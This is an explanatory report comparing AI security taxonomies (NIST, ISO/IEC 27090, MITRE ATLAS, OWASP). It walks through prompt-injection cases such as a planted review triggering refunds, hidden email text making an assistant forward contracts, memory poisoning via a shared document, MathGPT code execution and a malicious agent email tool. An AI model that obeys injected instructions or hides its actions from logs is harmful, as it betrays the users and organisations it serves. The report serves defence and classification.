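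Three defenses against evasion have held up better. Adversarial training adds manipulated examples with correct labels to the training data. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the model's most common answer. Formal verification proves mathematically that small changes to an input can't alter the output. The first two tend to reduce accuracy, and the third is hard to apply to large models.

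In its original form, differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one person's record from the training data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^*ε*, so a smaller *ε* means stronger privacy. The US Census Bureau used *ε* = 19.61 for its 2020 release, which would allow a factor of more than 300 million. The real protection may be much better than this worst case, but it is hard to measure. Differential privacy does nothing to stop model extraction, because it protects the training data and not the model.

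Vassilev and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt exists that will trigger the behavior. Training that makes the behavior rarer without eliminating it therefore leaves the model open to attack. They still consider testing worthwhile because it can close off many attacks and make the rest harder to carry out. But they suggest that developers design applications on the assumption that an exposed model will sometimes produce malicious output. The retailer could, for example, have ordinary software check each refund against the record of returned goods, regardless of the chatbot's output.

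Vassilev and colleagues deliberately do not say how an organization should weigh these risks when deciding whether to build or use an AI system. They also do not recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the application.

### What ISO/IEC 27090 contains

ISO and IEC sell the text of ISO/IEC 27090. People who haven't bought it depend on ISO's abstract, catalogue entries from national standards bodies, and commentary such as that of ISO27001security, which sets out the main parts:

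- Clause 5 is about applying information security.
- Clause 6 covers the types of potential compromise to AI systems.
- Clause 7 covers mitigations and how they interact with threats and with other mitigations.
- Annex A maps attacks to stages of the life cycle and to assets.
- Annex B describes AI-specific versions of conventional attacks.
- Annex C is about federated learning, in which several organizations or devices train a shared model without pooling their data.

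The dozen or so threats include data and model poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model), model theft, prompt injection and output injection. Output injection usually means that a model's output carries malicious content into other software.

For each threat, the standard describes the attack, its possible consequences and how to detect and mitigate it. An entry on the refund trick that followed this pattern would describe how hidden instructions reach the chatbot and the money the retailer could lose. It would then list warning signs, such as refunds without a matching return, and safeguards, such as limits on what the chatbot can pay out.

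For consequences over the life cycle, the standard also draws on ISO/IEC 22989, which defines AI terms, and ISO/IEC 5338, which covers life-cycle processes. For detection and mitigation, it draws on ISO/IEC 42001 and on ISO/IEC 38507, which covers AI governance. An organization that already uses ISO/IEC 42001 should therefore find some of the ideas familiar. ISO also stresses in its abstract that established cybersecurity practices remain essential.

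### How the scope narrowed

Work on the standard began in 2022. ISO/IEC closed comments on a committee draft on March 21, 2024, and a later draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) was open for public comment in Germany until July 9, 2025. The final-draft stage began on March 12, 2026, according to the catalogue record for ISO/IEC's draft, and publication followed in October. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090* attributes ISO's slow pace to the effort of getting everyone involved to agree.

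The 2024 draft and the one from ISO/IEC (2025) both covered "security threats and failures" in AI systems, but the published scope, as ISS gives it, covers "security threats and compromises specific to" AI systems. A failure can be an accident, while a compromise usually implies an attack, so the change suggests that the committee moved away from accidents. However, the German title of the final draft from ISO/IEC (2026) still contains the word *Fehlern*, meaning errors or faults, and the scope statements do not show how much of the advice changed.

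ISO27001security criticizes the standard for largely disregarding accidents and insiders. It also questions the standard's emphasis on detection, because general safeguards can work even when nobody has noticed an attack. For example, an account without permission to issue large refunds can't issue them, whether or not anyone has spotted the planted review. Finally, it objects that the standard considers threats to the owner of an AI system but leaves out harm to users and third parties, such as when spammers use AI to learn new techniques.

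Leaving insiders out of scope is harder to defend than leaving out power failures and ordinary software bugs, which are not specific to AI and which general security standards address. An employee with access to the training data can carry out the same poisoning attack as an outsider, probably with less effort. ISO/IEC 27091, a companion document on AI privacy, includes insider risk among its threats, according to ISO27001security, but this helps only where privacy is at stake.

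Vassilev and colleagues also exclude accidents, but their method handles insiders more easily. They classify attackers by what each one controls and knows, so an employee who alters training data is in the same class as an outsider who does. Their taxonomy does not cover how a company should supervise its staff.

### A research taxonomy and a consensus standard

Vassilev and colleagues based their taxonomy on a literature review, conversations with experts and their own research, and revised it after public comments. They cite more than 400 works and explain disputed results, failed defenses and open problems. The main text is 60 pages long, excluding the references and glossary. The April 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 27090 was 46 pages in all, according to its sales listing (ISO/IEC, 2025). The standard gives about a page of advice per threat, so it is quicker to use but has less room for evidence.

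Six authors could settle the wording of NIST's taxonomy among themselves, subject to NIST's approval. ISO/IEC 27090 went through rounds of comment by standards bodies, which may make it more persuasive to a customer or regulator outside the US. But formal agreement does not show that a defense works. The weaknesses that Vassilev and colleagues describe still apply when an organization uses the same defenses because the standard recommends them.

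In a 2024 presentation, van der Veer listed both NIST and the ISO/IEC 27090 project among the "active liaisons" of the OWASP AI Exchange, an open project on AI security. Agreement between their documents may therefore reflect shared discussion rather than two independent judgments. They may still define attacks differently. ISO27001security's summary of evasion, for example, includes manipulated training inputs, which NIST would class as poisoning.

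Because NIST's taxonomy is free, crosswalk links to it are easier to check than links to ISO/IEC 27090. Anyone can check a link to NISTAML.015 by opening NIST's PDF and reading the passage. Checking a link to a threat in clause 6 of ISO/IEC 27090 requires a copy of the standard, whose final draft cost at least €233.60 from the German standards body.

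## How do MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists classify attacks?

MITRE ATLAS breaks an attack into the steps an attacker takes, from early research on the target to the final damage. OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks the risks its contributors consider most serious, regardless of where they occur in an attack. One incident can therefore involve several ATLAS entries but only one or two from OWASP's list.

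### From ATT&CK to ATLAS

MITRE ATLAS classifies attacks on AI systems by tactic and technique, as does ATT&CK, MITRE's knowledge base of conventional cyberattacks. A tactic is the attacker's immediate goal, such as stealing passwords, and a technique is a method of reaching it, such as recording keystrokes. When the ATLAS website launched in June 2021, 14 of ATLAS's 16 tactics came from ATT&CK (MITRE, 2021).

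The July 2026 release, which MITRE (2026) publishes as a data file, also has 16 tactics, 14 of which link to a counterpart in ATT&CK. The table lists the tactics in the order of the ATLAS matrix, a chart with a column of techniques for each tactic. Asterisks mark the two tactics with no ATT&CK counterpart.

| Tactic | Identifier | What the attacker is trying to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | AML.TA0002 | Gather information about the target's AI |
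| Resource Development | AML.TA0003 | Create, buy or steal what the attack needs |
| Initial Access | AML.TA0004 | Get into the system |
| AI Model Access* | AML.TA0000 | Reach the model, directly or through a product |
| Execution | AML.TA0005 | Run malicious code |
| Persistence | AML.TA0006 | Keep access after restarts or password changes |
| Privilege Escalation | AML.TA0012 | Gain higher permissions |
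| Defense Evasion | AML.TA0007 | Avoid detection |
| Credential Access | AML.TA0013 | Steal account names and passwords |
| Discovery | AML.TA0008 | Learn how the AI environment is set up |
| Lateral Movement | AML.TA0015 | Move from one system to others |
| Collection | AML.TA0009 | Gather material worth stealing |
| AI Attack Staging* | AML.TA0001 | Prepare the attack on the model, for example by training a substitute |
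| Command and Control | AML.TA0014 | Send instructions to compromised systems |
| Exfiltration | AML.TA0010 | Take data out |
| Impact | AML.TA0011 | Manipulate, disrupt or destroy systems and data |

The total is the same as in 2021, but the creation dates in the file suggest that MITRE rebuilt the list in between. Ten of the tactics date from January 2022, while Lateral Movement was added only in October 2025. In describing that tactic, MITRE says that AI agents often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts, which makes them valuable to an intruder who wants to reach other systems.

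MITRE has to update ATLAS's links to ATT&CK when ATT&CK changes. In April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, as its *Updates* (2026) explains. Three months later, ATLAS, which MITRE also publishes, still had a single Defense Evasion tactic linked to the old ATT&CK identifier.

MITRE describes ATLAS's techniques as complementary to those in ATT&CK. MITRE's October release notes, *Updates* (2026), list 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the part of ATT&CK that covers company networks, far more than ATLAS has. A security team that used only ATLAS would miss many of the ordinary methods that attackers also use against AI systems.

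### How the entries fit together

Every ATLAS entry has an identifier that starts with "AML". Prompt injection, for example, is technique AML.T0051. Sub-techniques add three digits, so direct prompt injection is AML.T0051.000, indirect is AML.T0051.001, and AML.T0051.002 covers instructions that stay dormant until a later event triggers them. Mitigation identifiers start with AML.M, and case study identifiers start with AML.CS.

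ATLAS technique numbers run from AML.T0000 to AML.T0115, but the July 2026 release has 101 techniques because 15 numbers are unused. Identifiers are safer to cite than names because names can change. In September 2025, for example, MITRE renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation".

Eight of the 101 ATLAS techniques serve more than one tactic. Evading a model (AML.T0015) counts as Initial Access, Defense Evasion or Impact, depending on what the attacker gains. A disguise that fools a face-recognition check gets someone into a system (Initial Access), while a change to a malicious file may hide it from a detector (Defense Evasion).

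Prompt injection falls under Execution, a slightly awkward fit because MITRE describes that tactic as running malicious code. The sentence in the retailer's product review is plain English, but it plays a similar role to code by making the chatbot act for the attacker. In ATLAS, the refund trick would start with AML.T0051.001, continue with AI Agent Tool Invocation when the chatbot uses its refund tool, and end under Impact with the lost money.

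### What counts as evidence

MITRE grades each technique by the evidence behind it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced three levels of "maturity":

- **Feasible:** The technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** It has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** An attacker has used it in a real incident.

The scale implies that a technique must have worked at least in research to be added, because a purely hypothetical attack fits none of these levels. MITRE said it based an earlier group of generative AI entries on case studies of incidents that users or security researchers had discovered.

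A technique and its sub-techniques can have different levels. For example, "Acquire Public AI Artifacts", which covers collecting a target's published models, data and software, is realized, but its sub-technique for datasets is only demonstrated. Citing the parent technique's level could overstate the evidence for a specific variant. The levels also don't indicate frequency, since one known incident is enough for "realized" and further incidents don't change the level.

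The case studies show how much of the evidence comes from tests. MITRE labels each one as an incident or an exercise. Of the first 56 in the July 2026 file, 40 are exercises and 16 are incidents. Even some of the incidents did little or no damage:

- In the Clearview AI case, an outside researcher found that anyone could register for the company's private code repository.
- In July 2025, someone inserted code into Amazon's Q coding assistant that told an AI agent to wipe users' files and cloud resources. Amazon's security team found that a syntax error had stopped it from running.
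- A malware prototype from the same year contained a prompt injection that seemed designed to fool AI malware detectors. It did not work on the models that Check Point, a security company, tested.

ATLAS is therefore better evidence of what attackers can do than of what they usually do. The imbalance probably also arises because security companies gain attention by publishing successful exercises, while victims may prefer to keep quiet.

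### Tracing a case through the matrix

Case study AML.CS0053 involves Postmark, a service that sends email for other organizations. In 2025, an attacker impersonated Postmark on npm, a public registry of software packages, and published a tool that let AI agents send email through the service. The first versions were legitimate. After the package passed 1,000 downloads a week, the attacker released a version that sent them a hidden copy of every email by adding their address to the BCC line.

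The events correspond roughly to these tactics:

1. **Resource Development:** The attacker registered a convincing package name and built up a base of users.
2. **Initial Access:** Users installed the package and then upgraded to the malicious version. This is a supply chain attack, and ATLAS has a sub-technique for those that arrive through an agent's tools, AML.T0010.005.
3. **Exfiltration:** The tool sent the emails to the attacker whenever an agent used it. The closest technique is "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation".

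Whether Defense Evasion applies is debatable. The package's legitimate versions made users less suspicious, but MITRE describes the tactic as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software. AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging don't apply because the attacker never had to interact with a model. The same trick would have worked on an ordinary email program. The attack is relevant to AI security because the package was built for agents, and a defender who watched only for manipulated models or prompts would have missed it.

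MITRE links techniques to mitigations and explains in about a sentence how each one helps. Some mitigations are broad, such as AML.M0035, testing a system with controlled attacks, which is linked to 33 techniques and sub-techniques. AML.M0036, which limits the resources a request or agent can consume, is linked to four. For harmful agent tools, MITRE advises under AML.M0035 introducing an untrusted tool under controlled conditions and checking whether reviews and permission limits work. The Postmark package would probably have passed a review at installation because its early versions were harmless, so the test would also need to cover upgrades.

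### How fast ATLAS has grown

The figures in the table come from MITRE's release notes and data file. The last total for case studies is a minimum.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| July 2026 | 16 | 101 | 77 | 57 |

MITRE added 36 techniques to ATLAS in the first four years or so and 35 in the next ten months. Much of the new material is about agents. In the September 2025 release, developed with Zenity, MITRE added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, including ways to plant false information in an agent's memory and to find passwords in its configuration. So the Five Eyes agencies' May 2026 warning that ATLAS focuses on language models was already partly out of date.

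The project that Cunningham and Dotter describe also produced a form for proposing new entries, a filter that sorts techniques by maturity, and the first "rapid response report" on an emerging incident. Sixteen companies contributed, five of them banks. The contributors' knowledge of real attacks is valuable, but ATLAS may be less useful for attacks in sectors that take little part.

Secondary sources often give different totals. Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, last updated in August 2026, matches the July file. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 techniques for the November 2025 release. EC-Council, a training company, gives 170, which probably combines techniques and sub-techniques from an earlier release, since the July figures add up to 178. Because releases are monthly, a total is hard to interpret without a date.

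### OWASP's ten risks

People downloaded the 2026 edition of the Top 10 for LLM Applications more than 10,000 times in its first 48 hours, according to OWASP (2026). The entries below and their order come from an article SC Media produced in partnership with OWASP. The examples apply the entries to the retailer's chatbot.

| Rank | Risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | A planted review triggers a refund |
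| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The chatbot reveals another customer's address |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The chatbot can issue refunds of any size |
| 4 | Supply chain risks | The retailer installs a model that someone has tampered with |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | False examples in the training data make the chatbot favor one brand |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Someone sends endless long requests and runs up the bill |
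| 7 | Misinformation | The chatbot invents a returns policy |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | A user extracts the chatbot's private instructions |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | A search for product information brings up another company's documents |
| 10 | Improper output handling | The website runs code that appears in the chatbot's answer |

For each risk, OWASP lists attack scenarios, countermeasures and matching entries in other frameworks. For example, it tells developers to assume that users could discover a model's hidden context, which includes the system prompt, policy information and descriptions of the model's tools, and to keep passwords and other secrets out of it. It also warns them not to rely on hidden instructions alone to control what people are allowed to do, so a retailer can't dependably limit refunds with only a line in the system prompt.

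The ninth entry covers the technology behind AI memory, semantic search and retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model with the user's question. These systems store text as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning. If several customers share a system, an attacker may be able to infer the contents of another customer's documents even when the login controls work.

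Excessive agency means that a system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. The developer creates this condition, so unlike prompt injection it can exist without an attacker, and a chatbot with too much power can cause losses through an ordinary mistake. The two problems often combine. An injected instruction does little harm if the chatbot cannot act on it.

### How OWASP ranked them

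For the 2026 edition, OWASP combined an expert vote, weighted at 75%, with data on real incidents, weighted at 25%. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, describes the change as testing the community's expertise against thousands of incidents. Secondary accounts differ on the exact number, giving either 6,639 or 7,714.

With these weights, the expert vote can usually outweigh the incident data. Suppose both measures run from 0 to 100. A risk that scores 90 in the vote and 30 in the data would get 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 30 = 75. A risk that scores 60 in the vote and 90 in the data would rank lower, with 67.5, despite its much stronger incident record.

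Secondary accounts name prompt injection, excessive agency and misinformation as the main cases where the vote and the data differed. But in OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, names excessive agency as the risk on which "expert judgment and the record agree most clearly". Zenity has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Because these accounts conflict, excessive agency's third-place ranking is safer evidence of what experts worry about than of how often it causes incidents.

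Using incident data alone could distort the ranking, because people notice some failures much more easily than others. Anyone who knows the truth can spot a chatbot's false answer, but a successful poisoning attack may go undiscovered for years. A simple count would also give a harmless prank the same weight as a major theft. Experts can allow for these problems, but their votes may reflect whatever the field has been discussing lately. Their votes also aren't fully independent of the incident data, because experts read about the same incidents.

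OWASP's list is also not fully independent of ATLAS. Zenity helped MITRE write the ATLAS techniques for agents, and Zenity researchers carried out some of the exercises in the ATLAS case studies. Zenity also supports OWASP's project. If both publishers emphasize agents, that is partly because they listen to some of the same people.

Excessive agency moved up to third place in this edition. Entries change places between editions, so a reference by number also needs the year.

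### Overlap among OWASP's own lists

OWASP's other AI security publications include the December 2025 Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of 21 data security risks, and the AI Exchange, the open project with links to NIST and ISO/IEC 27090. OWASP's publications overlap in scope. OWASP describes the initiative behind the LLM list as covering language models, generative AI and "emerging Agentic AI systems", so its stated scope includes the subject of the agentic list. The list of data security risks must also overlap with the LLM list's entries on disclosure and poisoning.

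One of the ATLAS case studies shows the effect. In 2024, a researcher who publishes as Embrace the Red hid instructions in a shared Google Doc. When a ChatGPT user referred to the document, the instructions made ChatGPT save false facts to its memory, and these persisted in later conversations. At least four OWASP entries could apply:

| OWASP entry | List | Why it could apply |
|---|---|---|
| No. 1, Prompt injection | LLM applications | Hidden instructions started the attack |
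| No. 5, Data and model poisoning | LLM applications | The attacker corrupted data that the system relies on, although not its training data |
| No. 9, Vector and embedding weaknesses | LLM applications | The entry covers technology used for AI memory |
| ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning | Agentic applications | False memories affect the system's later behavior |

The first and last entries fit best, and they describe different parts of the attack. A tester with only the LLM list would probably file the attack under prompt injection, while one with the agentic list might choose memory poisoning. If they later combined their records, they could count one problem as two. This is easier to handle in MITRE ATLAS because a case study can include several techniques in order. ATLAS has one entry for the injection and another, "AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory", for its effect on the system's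 memory.

Some entries within the LLM list also overlap. Hidden context exposure is a kind of information disclosure, and a model poisoned before the developer downloads it is also a supply chain problem. OWASP acknowledges in the 2026 edition that the risks increasingly overlap. It also maps the LLM list to its own agentic list, which it names alongside NIST's and MITRE's work as one of the "leading industry frameworks".

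Separate lists let a company whose chatbot only answers questions skip most of the advice on agents, and a specialized list has room for problems that would never reach a general top ten. Keeping the lists separate made more sense when few language-model applications could take actions. Wilson describes AI as moving from models that generate content to agents that act autonomously, and the retailer's refund chatbot already does both. Its developers would have to read both lists and remove the duplicates themselves.

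### What each is good for

ATLAS is most useful for thinking through or describing an attack. MITRE intends it for threat assessments, red-team exercises and reports of new attacks. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), by the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends it for threat modeling, which means working out in advance how someone might attack a system. The company has found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a checkbox exercise. The company also suggests using ATLAS alongside a framework of controls.

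A second framework is needed because ATLAS includes mitigations but does not prescribe who should approve a new agent tool, how much risk an organization should accept or what records it should keep. The retailer can learn from the Postmark case to check upgrades, but someone at the company still has to be responsible for the checks.

OWASP's list is easier to start with, and its advice is for people who build applications. Its weakness is that it gives all of them the same ranking. In another ATLAS case study, an application called MathGPT used a language model to turn math questions into Python code and then ran the code. A researcher used prompt injection to make MathGPT run other code and obtained the application's secret key for the model. OWASP ranks improper output handling last, but isolating the code that the model produced should have been a high priority for MathGPT's developers.

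A top-ten list also does not show how far apart its entries are, and a developer who has addressed all ten may still be exposed to the risk that ranked eleventh.

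## Do the taxonomies agree about the same attack?

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that can read, search and send their email. An attacker sends an employee a message with instructions in white text on a white background. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the hidden text, finds confidential contracts in the mailbox and forwards them to the attacker. The main taxonomies all cover this attack, but they record different parts of it.

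### One email, ten entries

| Scheme | Entry | What it describes in this case |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | NISTAML.015, Indirect Prompt Injection | A third party's instructions arrived inside a message |
| | NISTAML.039, Compromising connected resources | The attacker reached the mailbox through the assistant |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Prompt injection | The attack as a whole |
| MITRE ATLAS | AML.T0051.001, indirect prompt injection | The assistant read the hidden instructions |
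| | AI Agent Tool Invocation | The assistant used its mail tools for the attacker |
| | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | The contracts left the company |
| OWASP LLM list (2026) | LLM01, Prompt Injection | Hidden text changed the assistant's instructions |
| | LLM02, Sensitive Information Disclosure | An outsider received confidential contracts |
| | LLM03, Excessive Agency | The assistant could send mail without asking |
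| OWASP agent list | ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack | The assistant pursued the attacker's goal |

Four of the five schemes have an entry for prompt injection, so analysts who use them should agree on how the attack began, but they would then record different things. Vassilev and colleagues list code 015 under three attacker goals, so the code alone doesn't show that this attacker wanted private mail. An analyst has to note the goal as well or add code 039, which appears only under privacy. An ATLAS user has to list three techniques because MITRE describes attacks as a series of steps.

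The three entries from OWASP's LLM list apply together for a different reason. LLM01 is an attack, LLM02 is a result, and LLM03 is a condition the developer created before the attack. LLM02 is the least certain to apply. *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, a guide from the security vendor CyberSaint, summarizes it as a model revealing private data through its outputs, but in this case the contracts left through a mail tool, and the summary on the employee's screen may have looked normal.

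The case for LLM03 is stronger. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a blog post by the security firm Citadelo, uses almost the same example. A tool that summarizes email needs only to read it, so the ability to send is already excessive. Citadelo distinguishes three faults, which a developer could fix separately: the tool can send mail at all, it can send as any user, and it can send without the user's confirmation.

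Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP's top-ranked risk has relatively few recorded incidents, and these choices may help explain why. A company that learns its contracts were exposed will probably log a data leak, and it may never discover the white text that caused it.

### Goals, techniques, weaknesses and consequences

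The most basic mismatch is that the schemes count different things. In the email case, the attacker's goal was to obtain private information, and the technique was indirect prompt injection. The weakness was that the assistant treated text in a message as a command, and the consequence was the loss of the contracts.

MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists software flaws. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) maps OWASP's 2025 LLM list to CWE and contrasts OWASP's practical list of critical risks with CWE's finely defined underlying weaknesses. OWASP also maps its 2026 list to CWE. Each link connects a risk to one possible cause. If several weaknesses contribute to the same risk, a developer who fixes only the mapped one can still be exposed.

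Linking different kinds of entries can also make them look equivalent. *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes seven weaknesses in how models reason and gives the best-fitting entries for them in OWASP's list and ATLAS. For "goal misalignment", it gives excessive agency from OWASP's list, and direct and indirect prompt injection from ATLAS. Excessive agency needs no attacker, and prompt injection can make even an assistant that can only read mail follow a hidden instruction. But someone reading across the "goal misalignment" row could conclude that excessive agency is OWASP's name for prompt injection.

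### Eleven attacks, matched with NIST and ATLAS

The schemes also differ in how finely they divide the subject. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) sorts known attacks into 11 types and matches them to the entries in NIST's 2025 taxonomy and ATLAS. The authors, who work at the Japan AI Safety Institute, made the matches themselves. They grouped attacks by technical method, regardless of the kind of AI or the attacker's goal, and recorded the impact separately.

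Their single type for prompt injection corresponds to six NIST codes, including both codes from the email case. But they separate attribute inference, model inversion and data reconstruction, which all match NIST's one code for reconstruction, 032. Converting records in either direction therefore loses information.

Kiribuchi and colleagues consider NIST's taxonomy repetitive. They argue that indirect prompt injection (015) and misaligned outputs (027) are the same attacks described in terms of different objectives, and they cite the three codes for model poisoning as another example. They had a reason to stress the repetition because they were proposing a simpler scheme, but the index supports their point about model poisoning.

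They also found attacks with no counterpart in one or both of the other schemes:

| Attack | What the attacker does | NIST match | ATLAS match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | Works out an undisclosed fact about someone in the training data | 032, Reconstruction | None |
| Property inference | Learns general facts about the training data | 034, Property Inference | None |
| Prompt stealing | Recovers a prompt that someone else wrote | 038, Data Extraction | None |
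| Code injection | Gets malicious code to run, for example from a model file | None | Two sub-techniques |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Trains a model further so that its safeguards fail | None | None |
| Rowhammer | Flips bits in a computer's memory by accessing nearby cells repeatedly | 031, Model Extraction | None |

Some of the matches are loose. Rowhammer is a method, and model extraction (031) is only one possible use of it, so the match doesn't fit an attack that flips bits to sabotage a model. The names can also mislead. Kiribuchi and colleagues match prompt stealing with data extraction, and they put NIST's prompt extraction (035), which sounds like the same attack, under prompt injection.

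ATLAS has grown since the comparison, but much of the new material is about agents, and none of the five attacks it lacked then is specific to agents. The growth is therefore weak evidence that MITRE has added those attacks.

A new edition can also create a gap. In 2025, NIST dropped its section on malicious model files, which had covered at least part of what Kiribuchi and colleagues call code injection.

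### What falls outside a taxonomy

Now suppose nobody attacked the email assistant. The employee told it to send the contracts to Alex, and it picked the wrong Alex from the address book. The company has lost the same documents, but NIST's taxonomy and ATLAS have no entry for the mistake, and ISO/IEC 27090 largely leaves out accidents. Excessive agency in OWASP's LLM list still applies, and so does information disclosure if read broadly.

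Leaving out accidents could exclude much of what goes wrong in practice. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) concludes that misuse and unreliable outputs dominate in real operations, while academic researchers favor novel attacks. That conclusion may be biased, because it supports the paper's own proposed taxonomy, which includes reliability and fairness. Still, a company that logged only events with a NIST code could not find out whether the conclusion was true.

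The taxonomies also differ on harmful content. If the employee tricks the assistant into writing phishing emails, the employee is the attacker and the victims are strangers. NIST counts this as misuse and indexes it under prompt injection. ATLAS has a separate technique for jailbreaks, AML.T0054. ISO/IEC 27090 concentrates on threats to the system's owner, so harm to the emails' recipients gets little attention.

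*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes a similar problem among the governance documents ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI RMF and the EU AI Act. It argues that a mapping can fail without anyone noticing when the documents differ in legal status, in whom they govern or in what they mean by risk. Two controls may look alike even though one protects a company and the other the public.

The boundaries are least settled for agents. *aiAuthZ* (2026) maps the kinds of attack in Agents of Chaos, a collection of documented attacks on agents, to OWASP's 2025 LLM list, ATLAS and a taxonomy from Cisco. It finds that none of the three has a category for tampering with records or denying an action afterwards. The paper presents a security system with a tamper-evident log, which was a reason to look for this gap, but none of the ten titles in OWASP's 2026 list refers to such tampering or denial either. In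 the email case, an assistant that could delete messages from the Sent folder could hide the theft. The Five Eyes agencies' 2026 paper on agents addresses the danger by advising organizations to deny agents write access to logs.

### Attacks absent from ATLAS

In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (December 2025), Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues looked for what ATLAS had missed. They collected 93 attack scenarios: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database (a public collection of AI failures and misuse) and 55 from the research literature. They used a system of AI agents running on GPT-4o to extract the tactics, techniques and affected stages from the papers. The version of ATLAS they used had 14 tactics, 52 techniques and 39 sub-techniques.

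Foundjem and colleagues reported 26 scenarios that were not in ATLAS: the 12 incidents and one scenario from each of 14 well-known papers. These are separate from the 26 scenarios they took from ATLAS. However, they could describe most of what happened in the new scenarios with techniques already in ATLAS, such as crafting adversarial data. They list model theft through commercial interfaces among the threats beyond ATLAS's coverage, but in their table they describe such thefts using ATLAS's technique for extracting a model. The study is therefore better evidence that ATLAS lacks case studies than that it lacks techniques, and they suggest using the scenarios to extend its case studies.

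Some of the incidents may be missing because they are outside ATLAS's main subject, attacks on AI systems. In one, criminals used AI to clone a company director's voice and steal $35 million, but they did not attack an AI system. Another was the theft of $50 million from the DAO, a cryptocurrency fund, and the study lists no AI model for that incident. Two of the 14 papers are also not mainly about attacks, since one introduced a defense and the other a way to train generative models.

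The quality of the labels also varies. Two security professionals checked the tags that place vulnerabilities in the AI life cycle and in layers of software and infrastructure, and their agreement was very high (0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce). But that check did not cover whether a threat was new to ATLAS. In another table, the column for ATLAS identifiers contains codes such as EXF-T1041, which readers can't look up because ATLAS technique identifiers start with AML.T.

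By July 2026, ATLAS had more than twice as many case studies as the version in the study, but the total doesn't show whether MITRE has added any of the 26 absent scenarios. Someone would have to check each scenario against the case studies to find out.

### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) compares frameworks by score. Its authors wrote it for Crew Scaler, an organization seeking nonprofit status, in response to a NIST request for information. It covers systems in which several agents share memory, use tools and assign each other tasks.

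Nguyen and colleagues began with a long technical description of how such systems work and had a generative AI model suggest what could go wrong. A specialist with an Nvidia certification in agentic AI reviewed the resulting list of about 1,700 candidate threats. The final list has 193 main threats in nine categories. They scored 16 frameworks against every threat on a three-point scale and set an average of 2 as the minimum they expected.

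OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative had the highest coverage, at 65.3%. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office did best for the development and operation stages. Across all 16 frameworks, the weakest categories were non-determinism (an agent may act differently each time), with an average of 1.231, and data leakage, with 1.340. Five of the threats were not covered by any framework.

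OWASP's leading score of 65.3% doesn't seem to be the share of threats it covered, because Nguyen and colleagues also report that no framework achieved majority coverage of any category. The two results are consistent if the scale runs from 1 to 3 and the percentage is the average score divided by 3. OWASP's average would then be 1.96, just below the minimum of 2 for majority coverage, and a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%.

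The way the list was made also lowers the scores. The prompts required the AI model to explain why each threat differed from those already documented for single systems, including those in NIST's taxonomy, so a framework written for single systems was bound to score badly. This may be why data leakage scored so low, even though ATLAS and OWASP both have entries for an ordinary leak such as the one in the email case. The scores measure how well the frameworks cover the added problems of multiple agents, and a company with one chatbot shouldn't read them as general grades.

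Some of the 193 threats are also close to duplicates. One is about interfaces that hide which tools an agent is using, with inline suggestions and chat windows as examples. Two later entries cover these examples separately, so a framework that ignored the problem would lose points for it three times. Nguyen and colleagues describe an expert review of the threats, but that review did not check the scores.

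Newer versions of the documents could change the results. The study predates NIST's November 2026 draft, which focuses on agents, and MITRE has been adding agent techniques to ATLAS quickly. A fair repeat would need the current documents and a list not designed around the gaps in the old ones.

### Words with more than one meaning

Some disagreements are only about names. OWASP calls the entries in its LLM list risks. Kiribuchi and colleagues call the same entries vulnerabilities, *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* also calls them security challenges, and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) includes the list among "threat catalogs". Similarly, NIST calls the loss of the contracts a privacy compromise, MITRE calls it exfiltration and OWASP calls it disclosure.

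It is harder to notice when people use the same word for different things:

- **Evasion:** NIST's evasion attacks fool a trained model, while ATLAS's Defense Evasion tactic is about avoiding detection.
- **Misaligned:** NIST's "misaligned outputs" are the result of an attack. In AI safety research, a misaligned model has goals that its developers didn't intend, and no attacker is necessary.
- **Inference:** This can mean running a trained model to get an answer, or an attack that deduces facts about its training data. Foundjem and colleagues use the word in both senses.
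- **Vulnerability:** Foundjem and colleagues define this as a flaw that attackers can exploit, but their examples include poisoning and evasion, which NIST classes as attacks.
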